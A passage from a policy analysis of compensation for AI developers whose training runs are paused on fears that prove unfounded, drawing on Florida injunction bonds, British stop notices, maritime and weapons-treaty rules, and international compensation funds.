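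A bond can therefore protect a public body in Florida by capping its liability. The court thought the arrangement fair because the city could have avoided unlimited liability by waiting for a full trial, asking for a bond, or withdrawing its request if the bond was too high. In the first appeal, an association of county attorneys had supported liability, arguing that if public bodies never had to pay, judges would always demand bonds to protect defendants, and injunctions would become harder to get.

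Under the $100,000 tort limit, an AI developer that lost $600 million would recover one six-thousandth of its loss, whereas full liability would cover all of it. The Land's End case also weakens the claim that courts can't expect public bodies to back their requests with public money, although the sums in that case were tiny by comparison. A state that believes a training run might cause a catastrophe also can't consider waiting for a trial, as a city can in a dispute over holiday rentals.

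OpenAI may therefore have better prospects of compensation in state court, which it tried to leave, than in federal court. Rule 65(c) exempts only the federal government from giving security, so a federal judge would have had to consider requiring it from Florida. But if the judge had set the amount at zero, OpenAI would normally have had no claim for damages. In state court, excusing Florida from a bond could leave the state liable for all of OpenAI's damages.

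### When a statute removes the bond

OpenAI faces the difficulty that a statute may prevent the judge from deciding whether to require a bond. Under section 60.08 of the Florida Statutes, injunctions that the state seeks under three listed provisions "shall issue without bond or surety". One of those provisions is section 501.207(1)(b), part of Florida's consumer protection act. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) invokes section 501.207 but also makes claims under common law, which is judge-made law.

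It is unsettled whether the state must pay damages for a mistaken injunction when section 60.08 excuses it from posting a bond. One argument for liability is that the section removes the bond without mentioning damages. The Supreme Court of Florida held that public bodies must pay for mistaken temporary injunctions "unless the Legislature has expressly limited" their liability, and the public health statute shows that the legislature knows how to set such a limit. The reason for excusing public bodies from bonds is also the same in both situations: they can pay damages themselves, so a surety is unnecessary. On this reading, section 60.08 only saves the state the cost and delay of arranging a bond.

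The state's best reply is that the judgment against the city depended on the judge's power to require a bond. The court reasoned that because a judge could have required one, a judge who waived it could still award damages. Under section 60.08, a judge cannot require a bond from the state. The state also cannot use a bond to cap what it might owe, an option that helped make unlimited liability fair to the city. The state could argue that it would be strange for a law passed for its benefit to expose it to larger claims than a city that posted a bond would face.

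The timing does not clearly support either side. The legislature passed section 60.08 in 2001, the same year as the second Provident judgment and three years after the first. It may have wanted to free the state from the liability that the 1998 judgment had created. But it did not write that into the section, though it could easily have done so.

The legal basis of any injunction against OpenAI could therefore greatly affect how much the company could recover if the injunction proved mistaken. If the judge restricted model development under the consumer protection act, section 60.08 would rule out a bond, and the open question would have to be resolved in OpenAI's favor before it could recover anything. If the judge acted only on the public nuisance claim, section 60.08 would not apply. The judge could then require a bond, which would cap the state's liability, or waive it, which would make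 the state its own surety for the full loss. OpenAI should ask the judge to state which claim supports each part of the order.

Similar cases in other states could further complicate any claim. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that eight more state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, so nine state courts now face many of the same allegations. If two of those courts banned the same training run, both bans proved wrongful, and OpenAI lost $600 million as a result, each state could argue that its own injunction caused no loss because the other would have stopped the run anyway. If both courts accepted that argument, OpenAI would recover nothing from either state. A pause law that lets several authorities act should make each liable for the whole overlapping loss, let them divide the payment between themselves, and prevent the developer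 from collecting twice.

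## British statutes that compensate for unfounded stop notices

British authorities normally owe nothing for loss they cause by lawfully enforcing a statute, but Parliament has made exceptions. Under three Acts, an official can halt building work, close a kitchen or block the sale of a product without asking a judge first, and the authority may have to compensate the business if the stop proves unfounded. The Acts define "unfounded" differently, and the developer in the running example, which lost $600 million, would get a different result under each.

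### Planning stop notices

When someone in England or Wales builds on or uses land without the necessary planning permission, the council can serve an enforcement notice that sets a deadline for correcting the breach. An appeal suspends this notice, often for months. Under sections 183 to 187 of the *Town and Country Planning Act 1990*, the council can also serve a *stop notice* to halt the activity in the meantime if it considers this "expedient". The stop notice normally takes effect at least three days after it is served, and no court has to confirm it.

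The council may have to pay if an inspector quashes the enforcement notice on legal grounds, or if the council withdraws that notice or the stop notice. It owes nothing if the inspector quashes the enforcement notice only because the development deserves permission, since the work was still unauthorised when the council stopped it. Compensation covers all loss "directly attributable" to the ban, including damages for any contract the claimant had to break to comply. Only people who occupied the land or had an interest in it at the time can claim. Under similar wording, an AI developer could recover what it had to pay a customer for delivering a model late, but the customer could not claim directly.

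Winning the appeal does not guarantee payment, because the Act excludes compensation for any activity that was a breach of planning control. This exclusion decided *Huddlestone v Bassetlaw District Council*, as reported by Estates Gazette. The council granted permission in 2006 on conditions that the claimants had to meet before starting work. They started without meeting them, and the council served a stop notice. An inspector allowed their appeal because breaking those particular conditions did not make the whole development unlawful. The Court of Appeal still refused compensation in 2019 because the work had breached the conditions. A pause law with the same exclusion could deny payment for any training run that broke a licence condition, even if the model was harmless.

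*Temporary stop notices*, under sections 171E to 171H, work faster. A council can issue one without an enforcement notice, and needs only to "think" that there is a breach and that the activity should stop immediately. The notice takes effect as soon as the council displays it on the land. It lasts up to 56 days in England and 28 in Wales, and the council cannot issue another for the same activity until it has taken some other enforcement action.

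The grounds for compensation are narrower here. Compensation is due only if the activity already had permission, someone obtains a certificate that it was lawful, or the council withdraws the notice. A council that discovers a mistake on day 10 therefore has a reason to let the notice expire instead of withdrawing it, at least if it doubts that the landowner could prove either of the other grounds. A pause law should not reward such delay, which would cost the developer about $13.3 million a day.

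### Emergency notices for food businesses

Section 12 of the *Food Safety Act 1990* lets an authorised officer serve an emergency prohibition notice on a food business that poses an imminent risk of injury to health. The officer has three days, counting the day of service, to apply to a magistrates' court, or to a sheriff in Scotland, and must give the owner at least one day's warning of the application. If nobody applies in time, the notice lapses. Otherwise it lasts until the court decides or the authority drops the application. In England, officers have a similar power under hygiene regulations from 2013, as the solicitor Gallagher explains.

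The authority must compensate the owner for any loss from obeying the notice unless the authority met the deadline and the court is satisfied that the risk existed when the officer served the notice. An authority that misses the deadline must therefore pay even if the kitchen was dangerous.

If the owner cleans the kitchen before the hearing, the authority must issue a certificate within three days of being satisfied that the risk has gone, and the certificate ends the notice. For compensation, the court still looks at the kitchen's condition on the day the notice was served, so the owner neither gains nor loses a claim by cleaning up quickly.

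### Suspension notices for consumer products

Under section 14 of the *Consumer Protection Act 1987*, an authority with reasonable grounds to suspect that goods breach a safety provision can, without going to court, issue a notice banning their sale for up to six months. A trader who objects must apply to have the notice set aside, and magistrates in England and Wales can do so only if satisfied that there was no breach.

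Reasonable suspicion justifies the notice but is no defence to a claim for compensation. Under the Act, the authority must compensate anyone with an interest in the goods for loss caused by the notice if the goods did not breach any safety provision and the claimant's own "neglect or default" did not lead to the notice. This is close to an outcome test, but it depends on whether the trader broke the rules, not on whether the goods were dangerous. The owner of a toy that the authority wrongly suspected of being flammable might therefore receive nothing if the toy lacked a compulsory warning label.

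| Notice | Trigger | Court check or time limit | When the authority pays | Loss covered | Claimant's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning stop notice | Council considers an early stop expedient | No court confirmation; ends if the enforcement notice fails | Enforcement notice fails on legal grounds, or council withdraws either notice | Loss directly attributable to the ban, including damages for broken contracts | No payment for activity in breach, or for loss that co-operation would have avoided |
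| Temporary stop notice | Council thinks a breach should stop immediately | No court confirmation; 56 days in England, 28 in Wales | Activity already had permission, has a certificate of lawfulness, or council withdraws the notice | Same | Same |
| Food emergency notice | Imminent risk to health | Authority must apply to court within three days | Authority misses the deadline, or court is not satisfied that the risk existed at service | Any loss from obeying the notice | No exclusion |
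| Product suspension notice | Reasonable suspicion of a safety breach | Up to six months; trader must apply to court | Goods breached no safety provision | Any loss the notice caused | No payment if claimant's neglect or default led to the notice |

### When the business helped cause the alarm

The "neglect or default" exclusion is all or nothing. Suppose the engineer in the running example had mixed up two files and sent the safety organisation test results from a different model. Because the engineer worked for the developer, the regulator could argue that the developer's neglect caused the pause. If an arbitrator agreed, the developer would lose its whole $600 million claim over one employee's error, however poorly the regulator had checked the results.

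The exclusion applies separately to each claimant. A wholesaler that owns suspended goods can still claim even if the manufacturer's carelessness caused the alarm. If a pause law used the same wording and let cloud companies claim for lost rent, the developer's mistakes would not bar their claims.

The planning rule on co-operation is more proportionate. If the council formally required a claimant to provide information, the rule denies compensation only for loss that the claimant could have avoided by providing it or otherwise co-operating. A developer that prolonged the review by 15 days by withholding its training logs would lose $200 million of its claim and keep $400 million. A pause law should adopt this approach and state that honestly reporting an alarming test result is never neglect. Otherwise, a developer could lose its right to compensation by being open about its tests.

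### Whether fear of compensation deterred councils

Most of the evidence on whether these schemes discourage officials concerns planning. In April 1989 the government published a review of planning enforcement by the barrister Robert Carnwath, which the environment secretary generally welcomed (Hansard, 1989). According to Estates Gazette, the department had commissioned the review because it increasingly recognised that the system was not working. Carnwath's recommendations formed the basis of the Planning and Compensation Act 1991, which rewrote the rules on stop notices and added the current wording of the exclusion for activities in breach.

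Even with that exclusion, councils rarely served stop notices. The Department for Communities and Local Government's *Review of The Planning Enforcement System in England* (2006) counted 159 in 2004/5, compared with 5,022 enforcement notices. In the Welsh Government's *Research into the Review of the Planning Enforcement System in Wales* (2013), by the consultants Arup and Fortismere Associates, planning authorities reported five stop notices and 603 enforcement notices over 30 months from 2010.

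The Welsh study found that compensation was "an important factor" in the low use of stop notices and could be a major concern for elected councillors. In one case, a riding centre began laying hard surfaces on a protected wildlife site. The council served a stop notice to prevent irreparable harm, but worried that some of the work might have had permission.

Councils had reason to worry, because their enforcement notices often failed. In about a fifth of the 355 appeals the study counted over the same period, either the council withdrew its notice (56 appeals) or an inspector quashed it on legal grounds (12). If councils had also served stop notices in those cases, many of the failures could have led to compensation claims.

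But the evidence that fear of compensation kept the numbers low comes mainly from interviews, and there are other plausible explanations. Welsh councils were short of enforcement staff and usually preferred to negotiate, and many breaches are not urgent enough to need an immediate stop. Under the same compensation rule, English councils served about 3.2 stop notices per 100 enforcement notices, nearly four times the Welsh rate of 0.8. The figures come from different years, but a gap that large suggests that liability was only part of the explanation.

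Payouts seem to have been rare. No Welsh authority in the survey reported paying compensation for a stop notice, although five notices are too few to show much. Mitchell, in Local Government Lawyer, described the Huddlestone case as the first in which any court had considered section 186. But an earlier claim reached the Lands Tribunal, a specialist body for property disputes, according to the legal database BAILII. The owner of an old colliery tip and his company sought the royalties they had lost while stop notices prevented tipping. The shortage of claims may mean that councils exaggerated the risk of claims, or that they served stop notices only when they were almost certain to win.

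Temporary stop notices reduced councils' risk of liability, but ministers introduced them mainly for speed. Hill (2004), then housing minister, told Parliament that the notices would let councils stop a breach at once and decide within 28 days what to do next. The Office of the Deputy Prime Minister's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Town and Country Planning (Temporary Stop Notice) (England) Regulations* (2005) gives the same reason. Some respondents to its consultation wanted even narrower grounds for compensation. By contrast, *What is wrong with temporary stop notices?* (2005), an article in a planning law journal, warned that councils might close businesses for up to 28 days without any liability.

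English councils served about 2,200 temporary notices between 2005 and 2012, according to the Welsh study. The annual number peaked at 530 in 2006/7 and then settled at 250 to 300, well above the 159 ordinary stop notices served in 2004/5. People interviewed for the study thought Scottish councils were more willing to use temporary notices because nobody could appeal against them and the threat of compensation was low. Their view supports the idea that liability had held councils back. But temporary notices are also quicker and simpler, so the higher numbers don't show how much of the increase came from the lower risk of paying compensation.

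The planning evidence makes it plausible that a regulator paying compensation from its own budget would hesitate to order a training pause, but it gives no reliable estimate of how many justified pauses would not be ordered as a result. The sums also differ greatly, so a council's worry about a builder's lost profits is a weak guide to how an AI regulator would react to a possible $600 million bill.

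### The food rule applied to a training pause

The food rule is the clearest of the three because it sets a deadline, makes payment the default and specifies when the risk must have existed. If the same rule applied in the running example, the regulator would have three days to apply to a court. If it missed the deadline, the pause would lapse and the regulator would owe about $40 million, even if the model was dangerous. If it applied in time, the pause could continue during the experts' review. When they found no danger on day 45, the regulator would owe the full $600 million unless it could still satisfy the court that the risk had existed on the day of the order. An inconclusive review would probably have the same result, because the regulator would have to prove the risk.

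The word "risk" would be a problem in a law on training pauses, though. Rats in a kitchen create a risk to health even if no customer falls ill. A court might similarly decide that a 10% chance of catastrophe was a real risk on the day of the order, and the developer would get nothing even though the review had cleared its model. Lawmakers who want an outcome test should therefore make the court ask whether the checkpoint saved that day had the dangerous capability, not whether it posed a risk.

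A pause law should also use the early hearing only to decide whether the pause may continue, and leave compensation until the review is complete. Inspectors can examine a kitchen in a day, but a model may take weeks to test. A court that ruled in the first week would have little more than the regulator's preliminary evidence, and its finding could end the developer's claim before the review had properly begun. The law should also deduct any loss that the developer could have avoided by co-operating, as the planning rule does but the food rule does not.

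### If an international body had to pay

A food business can take a British council to arbitration and enforce the award in court. International organisations usually have immunity from national courts, so a developer could be entitled to compensation from one and have no way to collect it. The draft treaty for an International Superintelligence Agency adds another obstacle because it lets only states bring disputes. A treaty that copied the food rule would need to waive the organisation's immunity for compensation claims or give developers access to an arbitration panel whose awards bind the organisation.

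A compensation scheme for AI training pauses would also need a substitute for the magistrates' court. If experts employed by the body that ordered the pause did the confirmation review, they would know that clearing the model could cost their employer $600 million. An independent panel should decide whether the danger was real, and it would have to be available within three days of an order.

Funding the compensation would be harder. If the body had an annual budget of $300 million, one unfounded pause would cost it $600 million, or two years' income. Member states would have to agree in advance to cover such claims. If the developer's home state contributed 40% of the budget, its taxpayers would pay $240 million of the compensation. Rival states would share the rest, and might resist paying a company whose delay had helped their own developers.

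The treaty could instead require the developer's home state to pay the developer under domestic law and then recover the money from the body. The developer could then use courts it already knows, but its government would bear the risk that the other members refuse to pay.

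## Treaty duties to pay for unfounded boardings, detentions and inspections

States have agreed to pay for some mistakes that harm other states, mostly mistakes made at sea. If a warship boards a foreign ship on a suspicion that proves unfounded, the ship is generally entitled to compensation. Under weapons treaties, a state that abuses its right to demand an inspection may have to pay for the inspection, but not for the inspected state's losses. An AI agreement would be more like the weapons treaties, but a paused developer's losses would be more like those of a detained ship.

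### Boarding and seizure at sea

On the high seas, normally only a ship's flag state (the country where its owner registered it) may police it. But Article 110 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets a warship board a foreign merchant ship that it reasonably suspects of piracy, slave trading or unauthorised broadcasting, of having no nationality, or of hiding that it has the same nationality as the warship. In the text reprinted by IHRDA, a human rights institute, Article 110(3) entitles the ship to compensation for "any loss or damage" if the suspicions "prove to be unfounded" and the ship has done nothing to justify them.

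This rule is an outcome test with an exception for the ship's own conduct. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted an earlier version in 1956, called it a severe penalty but thought it necessary to prevent abuse. Under the same rule, the developer in the running example would recover its $600 million unless it had done something to justify the suspicion. An AI treaty would need to word this exception more tightly, because hardly any paused developer would be paid if a model's alarming test results counted as the developer's own act.

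Under Article 106, a state that seizes a ship on suspicion of piracy is liable to the flag state only if it acted "without adequate grounds", which is a reasonableness test. Article 110(3) gives the right to compensation to the ship instead, but does not specify who must pay or where the owner can claim.

A 2005 protocol on crimes at sea fills some of these gaps. It lets states board ships suspected of carrying materials for weapons of mass destruction, if the flag state consents. The boarding state is liable if the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it. It is also liable if it did more than was reasonably necessary given the information it had, even if the suspicion was correct. Under a similar rule, a developer whose model was dangerous could still claim $400 million if the last 30 days of a 45-day pause were plainly excessive. The protocol also requires states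 to provide "effective recourse" but lets them choose its form.

### The Saiga award

In October 1997 Guinean patrol boats arrested the *Saiga*, a tanker that sold fuel to fishing boats off West Africa, for breaking Guinea's customs laws. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *Tribunal Awards US $2,123,357 as Compensation for Arrest and Detention of Vessel* (1999) reports that, by 18 votes to two, the judges ruled the arrest unlawful and awarded the flag state, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, US$2,123,357 with interest.

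Guinea correctly suspected that the tanker had sold the fuel, but it had no right to enforce its customs laws in those waters. The award is therefore a precedent for measuring the loss from an unlawful stop, rather than for paying compensation after an honest mistake. It covered repairs, lost hire, the cargo that Guinea had unloaded, and the detention and injury of people on board. In the full judgment, *The M/V "Saiga" (No. 2) Case* (1999), the tribunal refused to add money for the violation of Saint Vincent's own rights because it thought it was enough to declare that Guinea had acted wrongly.

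Guinea objected that Saint Vincent was claiming on behalf of foreigners. A Cypriot company owned the ship, a Swiss company had chartered it, and the crew was mostly Ukrainian. The tribunal ruled that the flag state could claim for the ship and everyone with an interest in its operation. An AI treaty could treat a training run the same way. The developer, the cloud company and the owner of the chips might come from three countries, but one state could bring a single claim for all of them. That would make it easier to avoid counting the same loss twice.

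The tribunal ordered the ship's release, in return for financial security, on 4 December 1997, but Guinea did not release it until 28 February 1998, 86 days later (International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, 1999). A delay of that length after a review had cleared a model would cost the developer more than $1.1 billion, at $13.3 million a day. A pause should therefore end when the reviewers clear the model, without a further decision by the state that imposed it.

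### Undue detention in port

Port officials may also inspect foreign ships and detain those that are unsafe or likely to pollute. Two treaties, SOLAS on safety at sea and MARPOL on pollution from ships, govern most of these inspections. Regulation 19 in the first chapter of SOLAS and Article 7 of MARPOL both require officials to make every effort not to detain or delay a ship "unduly", and entitle the ship to compensation if it is unduly detained or delayed.

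An inspector who reasonably mistakes harmless rust for a structural weakness has not necessarily detained the ship unduly, so the standard is closer to a reasonableness test than to Article 110(3). Neither treaty defines "unduly" or creates a tribunal for claims. Owners generally have to sue in the courts of the country that detained the ship, and EU law puts the burden of proof on them. Claims can fail even after a long detention. A Canadian trial judge awarded damages to the owners of the *Lantau Peak*, a Malaysian ship that inspectors detained in Vancouver for months in 1997, but an appeal court overturned the award in 2005.

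### The Yinhe

In 1993 the United States acted on intelligence that the *Yinhe*, a Chinese cargo ship, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. John Tkacik, then a China specialist in the State Department's intelligence bureau, recalls in ADST's *Spy vs. Spy* (2018) that the supposedly "solid gold" information went straight to the president. The suspected chemicals, thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride, can be used to make mustard gas and nerve gas. China said the goods bound for Iran were stationery, metals and machine parts.

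US Navy ships and aircraft followed the *Yinhe* in the Persian Gulf for nearly a month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship*. China eventually agreed to an inspection in the Saudi port of Dammam, where Saudi inspectors worked with American experts. The ship carried about 600 containers, and the suspect one held toys, ballpoint pens and other harmless goods.

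China demanded a public apology and compensation for all its financial losses. The State Department's spokesman called the incident "unfortunate" but refused to apologize or pay the $13 million that China claimed, according to the South China Morning Post's *Yinhe incident shows US in a bad light*.

The boarding rules would not have entitled China to compensation. The Law of the Sea Convention was not yet in force, and Article 110 does not list chemical cargo as a ground for boarding. The Americans also did not board the ship at sea, but followed it until China consented to a search in a third country's port. The United States could therefore decide whether to pay.

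A government could also stop a training run indirectly, by threatening another state with sanctions until that state persuades the developer to stop "voluntarily". The treaty should treat a written demand from one member to another as a formal demand, with the same liability, as with a regulator's informal request to a developer.

The search did not explain what had gone wrong either. Before the search, the Los Angeles Times (1993) listed several possibilities, including that the intelligence was wrong or that the ship had already unloaded or dumped the chemicals. Tkacik wondered whether someone had set the United States up. A state that suspects a dangerous training run might similarly claim that the developer had shown the reviewers a different model. To prevent that dispute, the pausing body should record a cryptographic hash (a digital fingerprint) of the checkpoint on the day it orders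 the pause.

### Abusive requests under weapons treaties

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a procedure for suspicions like the one about the *Yinhe*. Under Article IX, any member can request a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member's territory, and the other state cannot refuse. The Executive Council of 41 member states has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only if three-quarters of its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention.

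After the inspection, the council considers whether the requesting state abused its right to request one. If it did, the council must examine whether that state should bear "any of the financial implications" of the inspection, but does not have to order payment. A state that made an honest mistake would pay nothing. The quoted phrase most naturally refers to the costs of carrying out the inspection, such as travel and laboratory work, and the convention gives a factory no express right to compensation for lost production. If an abusive inspection of an AI developer cost $3 million and the resulting pause cost $600 million, a state that paid only for the inspection would cover 0.5% of the combined cost.

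The convention also limits the inspected party's loss by allowing inspectors no more than 84 hours at the site unless the host state agrees to an extension. A training pause of that length would cost about $47 million. But a short deadline cannot limit the loss when a confirmation review takes weeks. Developers would also worry about leaks, because a stolen copy of a model's parameters could cost them more than the delay. The convention protects confidential information but exempts the inspecting organisation from liability if its staff leak it.

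The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has stronger penalties. At least 30 of the 51 states on its Executive Council must approve an on-site inspection. If the council rejects a request or ends an inspection because the request was frivolous or abusive, it must consider penalties under Article IV. It can make the requesting state pay for the preparations, or suspend its right to request inspections or serve on the council. A rich state would probably mind losing those rights more than paying the bill. But Article IV does not require compensation for the inspected state either, even though an inspection can last 130 days.

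Neither set of penalties has been tested in practice. No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty, and the test-ban treaty is not in force because several states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. The absence of abusive requests therefore does not show that the penalties deter them.

### Finland, Denmark and the Great Belt bridge

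In 1991 Denmark asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ) to make Finland promise to cover Denmark's losses. Denmark was building a road and rail link across the Great Belt, a strait between the Baltic and the North Sea, and its planned East Bridge would leave 65 metres of clearance. The Finnish company Rauma-Repola built drill ships and oil rigs too tall to pass underneath, and Finland argued that the bridge would violate its right of free passage.

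Finland sued in May and asked for provisional measures, the ICJ's equivalent of a temporary injunction, to stop any construction that would block those vessels. Denmark asked the court to refuse. If the court did order a halt, Denmark wanted Finland to promise compensation for "any and all losses" should Finland lose the main case.

In written observations published by the International Court of Justice, Denmark put the cost of a three-year suspension to the state-owned company building the link at $453 million, made up of $126 million in extra project costs, $156 million in extra interest and $171 million in lost net earnings from tolls. This figure excluded wider losses to the Danish economy. Denmark's lawyers thought the bridge would cost Rauma-Repola no more than $10 million over the next decade. Finland estimated that dismantling and reassembling a single rig's drilling tower could cost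 more than $10 million.

Representing Denmark before the International Court of Justice (ICJ, 1991), Per Magid argued that anyone who obtains an injunction and then loses the case must pay for the harm it caused. He presented this as a general principle of law, which the ICJ may apply even if no treaty contains it. He supported the claim with a survey of nine legal systems, those of Denmark, Finland, Norway, Sweden, Germany, Italy, France, England and the United States. Finland had compared its own request to an ordinary injunction against a neighbour's building work, and Magid asked why it accepted that comparison but rejected the liability that came with it. He thought the risk of having to pay would "encourage moderation".

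In the International Court of Justice's *Public sitting held on Thursday 4 July 1991* (1991), Tullio Treves replied for Finland that the court had never ordered such a promise, and that the judges of its predecessor, the Permanent Court of International Justice, had left a proposal for security out of their rules in 1922. He said that nine Western legal systems did not represent the world and that they disagreed with one another. Finnish law, for example, required fault. He argued that states can choose whether to accept the court's jurisdiction, so another financial risk would discourage them from using it. He also objected that Finland would have to pay for something lawful, since a state does nothing wrong by asking a court to protect its rights.

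Treves was right that Magid had overstated how far national laws agree. For instance, American bonds usually cap recovery, and English judges can decline to enforce an undertaking. But his objection to paying for lawful acts is weaker, because Article 110(3) makes states pay for boardings that were lawful at the time. The argument about discouraging states is the most serious for AI. A state that might owe $600 million for an honest request could refuse to join the agreement, or join and never report what it knows.

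The International Court of Justice did not have to choose between these arguments in *Passage through the Great Belt (Finland v. Denmark)* (1991). The judges unanimously refused to order a halt because the matter was not urgent. Denmark had assured them that nothing would block the channel before the end of 1994, and they expected to decide the case by then. They also warned that they might eventually order Denmark to modify or dismantle the works, so Denmark could keep building only at its own risk. A court could not safely let an AI developer continue on the same terms if the danger might arise during training.

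The case was settled before a final judgment. Finland notified the court in September 1992, according to the International Court of Justice's *Case concerning Passage through the Great Belt (Finland v. Denmark)* (1992). Denmark reportedly paid 90 million kroner, or about $13 million at the exchange rate used in Denmark's written observations. That was around 3% of what Denmark had expected a suspension to cost.

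### A company's direct claim against Canada

Finland sued partly to protect a private company, which could not have gone to the ICJ itself. Investment treaties sometimes let companies claim directly. S.D. Myers, an American company, planned to import Canadian waste containing PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, and destroy it in Ohio. In November 1995 Canada banned exports of the waste, and the ban lasted about 16 months. Myers brought an arbitration claim against Canada under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA).

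The arbitrators ruled for Myers in 2000, finding that Canada had imposed the ban mainly to protect Canadian waste companies from competition and had no legitimate environmental reason for it. In 2002 they awarded C$6.05 million plus interest for business Myers had lost or had to postpone. They rejected a separate claim that the ban amounted to expropriation, because it had only delayed an opportunity.

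The award supports compensation for delay, but only when a state has treated a foreign investor unfairly. A regulator that paused a training run on a genuine 10% estimate, and treated foreign and domestic developers alike, would probably have a good defence. An American developer paused by its own government could not have brought a claim under NAFTA. States have become more wary of direct claims by investors. The agreement that replaced NAFTA in 2020 ended them between the United States and Canada, apart from a transition period for existing investments.

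### Who should pay, and to whom

Several states might share responsibility for one pause. For example, one state might supply the intelligence and request the pause, an international agency might order it, and another state, where the data centre is, might enforce it. If the treaty said only that the developer "shall be compensated", as Article 110(3) does for ships, each of them could tell the developer to claim from someone else.

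The state that enforces the pause should pay the developer first and then recover the money, because it has the most direct control over the run. If the request was dishonest or reckless, the requesting state should reimburse the full $600 million, including the developer's losses that the weapons treaties don't cover. If the request was an honest mistake, the members should share the cost, for example through a compensation fund. But a state that prolonged the review by refusing access should pay for the extra days.

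This arrangement would also give the developer a direct claim without letting it sue a rival foreign government. If only states could claim, the developer would depend on its own government. International law generally lets a government drop or settle a company's claim for its own reasons, so the government could give up a $600 million claim as part of a trade deal. A direct claim against the enforcing state would prevent that, and the governments could still negotiate over who ultimately pays.

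### Who should decide, and how to make states pay

A council of member states is a poor judge of whether one of its members abused the treaty. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would make this problem worse, because its council would initially consist of only the United States and China. If each had a veto, neither could be found liable without its own consent. Separate arbitrators, rather than the independent panel that reviews the model, should decide whether the request was abusive and how much compensation is due.

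The arbitrators would need to see secret evidence, but a state might refuse to reveal how it learned about a training run, just as any government would hesitate to reveal the intelligence behind a case like the *Yinhe*. The treaty could let a few arbitrators with security clearance examine the material in private. If the state still refused to produce it, the arbitrators should treat the request as unsupported when deciding who pays, because otherwise a state could avoid liability by classifying its evidence.

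Winning an award does not guarantee payment. If a state ignores an ICJ judgment, the other side can ask the UN Security Council to act, but the United States and China can each veto the Council's decisions. The United States did so in 1986 after losing a case to Nicaragua. Arbitration awards can be easier to enforce. The 1965 convention that created the World Bank's centre for investment disputes requires member states' courts to enforce an award's financial terms as they would a final domestic judgment. But much of a foreign government's property is still immune from seizure.

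It would be safer to secure the money before a pause begins. Each state with the right to request pauses could keep a $200 million guarantee at a bank in a neutral country, enough to cover 15 days of the developer's losses in the running example. The bank would pay when the arbitrators issued an award, without needing the state's consent. The state would remain liable for any part of the award the guarantee didn't cover, and could lose its right to request further pauses until it paid, much as the test-ban treaty allows when a state makes abusive requests. A state that lost this right should still be able to submit evidence as an informant, because it may be the first to learn of a dangerous run.

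## Compensation funds financed by industry or states

A compensation fund could cover the cost of an unfounded pause when the request was an honest mistake. Two large international funds have compensated victims, one for oil spills and the other for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. Neither pays businesses stopped by a mistaken precaution, so they are mainly useful as examples of how to raise and distribute money. A closer precedent for the payment itself is the European Union's use of public money to compensate vegetable growers after German officials wrongly blamed Spanish cucumbers for a deadly *E. coli* outbreak in 2011.

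### The oil pollution funds

The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds) are two intergovernmental organisations, the 1992 Fund and the Supplementary Fund, that compensate people for oil spills from tankers. The 1992 Fund had 122 member states in November 2025, according to Comité Maritime International's *The IOPC Funds*. The shipowner pays first and is liable even when not at fault. The owner must carry insurance, but can normally limit its liability to an amount based on the ship's size (IOPC Funds, 2025). The 1992 Fund pays when that amount is too small to cover the damage.

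The money comes from companies that receive oil. Anyone who receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a member state in a calendar year must contribute (IOPC Funds, 2025). Governments report how much each company received, and the 1992 Fund invoices the companies directly. Oil counts each time it arrives in port after a sea journey, even from another port in the same country. IOPC Funds' *Contributing oil received in the calendar year 2024* (2026) puts India's share of the total at 17.27%, Japan's at 9.95% and South Korea's at 9.83%.

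A General Fund covers running costs and about the first £4.1 million of each incident (4 million special drawing rights, the International Monetary Fund's unit of account). For a costlier spill, the 1992 Fund opens a separate account and charges companies based on how much oil they received in the year before the spill, so a company can't reduce its share afterwards by importing less. The General Fund levy due in March 2026 was £8 million, or about half a penny per tonne, and levies for three earlier spills came to £26.5 million. Contributors get back any surplus once all claims are settled. After the *Erika* spill off France in 1999, they recovered £51.2 million of the £118 million they had paid.

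According to IOPC Funds' *Compensation and Claims Management* (2025), claimants must show that they have already suffered a loss, link it to contamination from the spill, and put a figure on it. Any clean-up or similar measures they claim for must have been reasonable. People who lose income can claim at intervals, such as monthly, and the assessors estimate what they would have earned in each period (IOPC Funds' *Claims information pack*). A claimant who rejects the assessment can sue the 1992 Fund, despite its international status, in the courts of the country where the damage occurred.

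All claimants from one spill share the 1992 Fund's limit of SDR 203 million (about £208 million), which includes whatever the shipowner pays. In states that have joined the Supplementary Fund, the limit rises to SDR 750 million (about £767 million). If valid claims exceed the limit that applies, every claimant recovers the same proportion of their claim. The UK's *Merchant Shipping Act 1995* reproduces this rule for the higher limit.

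Nobody knows the total of all claims when the first ones arrive. After the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, about €172 million was available under the lower limit then in force, while the governments affected estimated losses of around €1 billion. The 1992 Fund at first paid only 15% of each assessed loss, because paying early claimants in full could have left nothing for later ones. The Fund was still collecting money for the spill in 2014.

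### The UN Compensation Commission

In 1991 the UN Security Council held Iraq liable for direct losses from its invasion and occupation of Kuwait, and created a fund and a commission to compensate for them. Iraq had to pay a share of its oil export revenue into the fund. *Letter dated 10 February 2022 from the President of the Governing Council* (Gaffey, 2022) reported that the commission dealt with almost 2.7 million claims for a total of $352 billion. The commission awarded $52.4 billion, about 15% of the amount claimed, to some 1.5 million claimants.

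The commission divided claims into six categories:

| Category | Claimants | How the commission set the amount |
|---|---|---|
| A | People who had to leave Kuwait or Iraq | Fixed at $2,500 per person or $5,000 per family |
| B | People with serious injuries, or whose spouse, child or parent was injured or died | Fixed at $2,500 per injury or death, up to $10,000 per family; larger losses could go into other categories |
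| C | Individuals with losses up to $100,000 | Mass-processing methods |
| D | Individuals with larger losses | Individual review |
| E | Companies and state-owned enterprises | Individual review |
| F | Governments and international organisations, including for environmental damage | Individual review |

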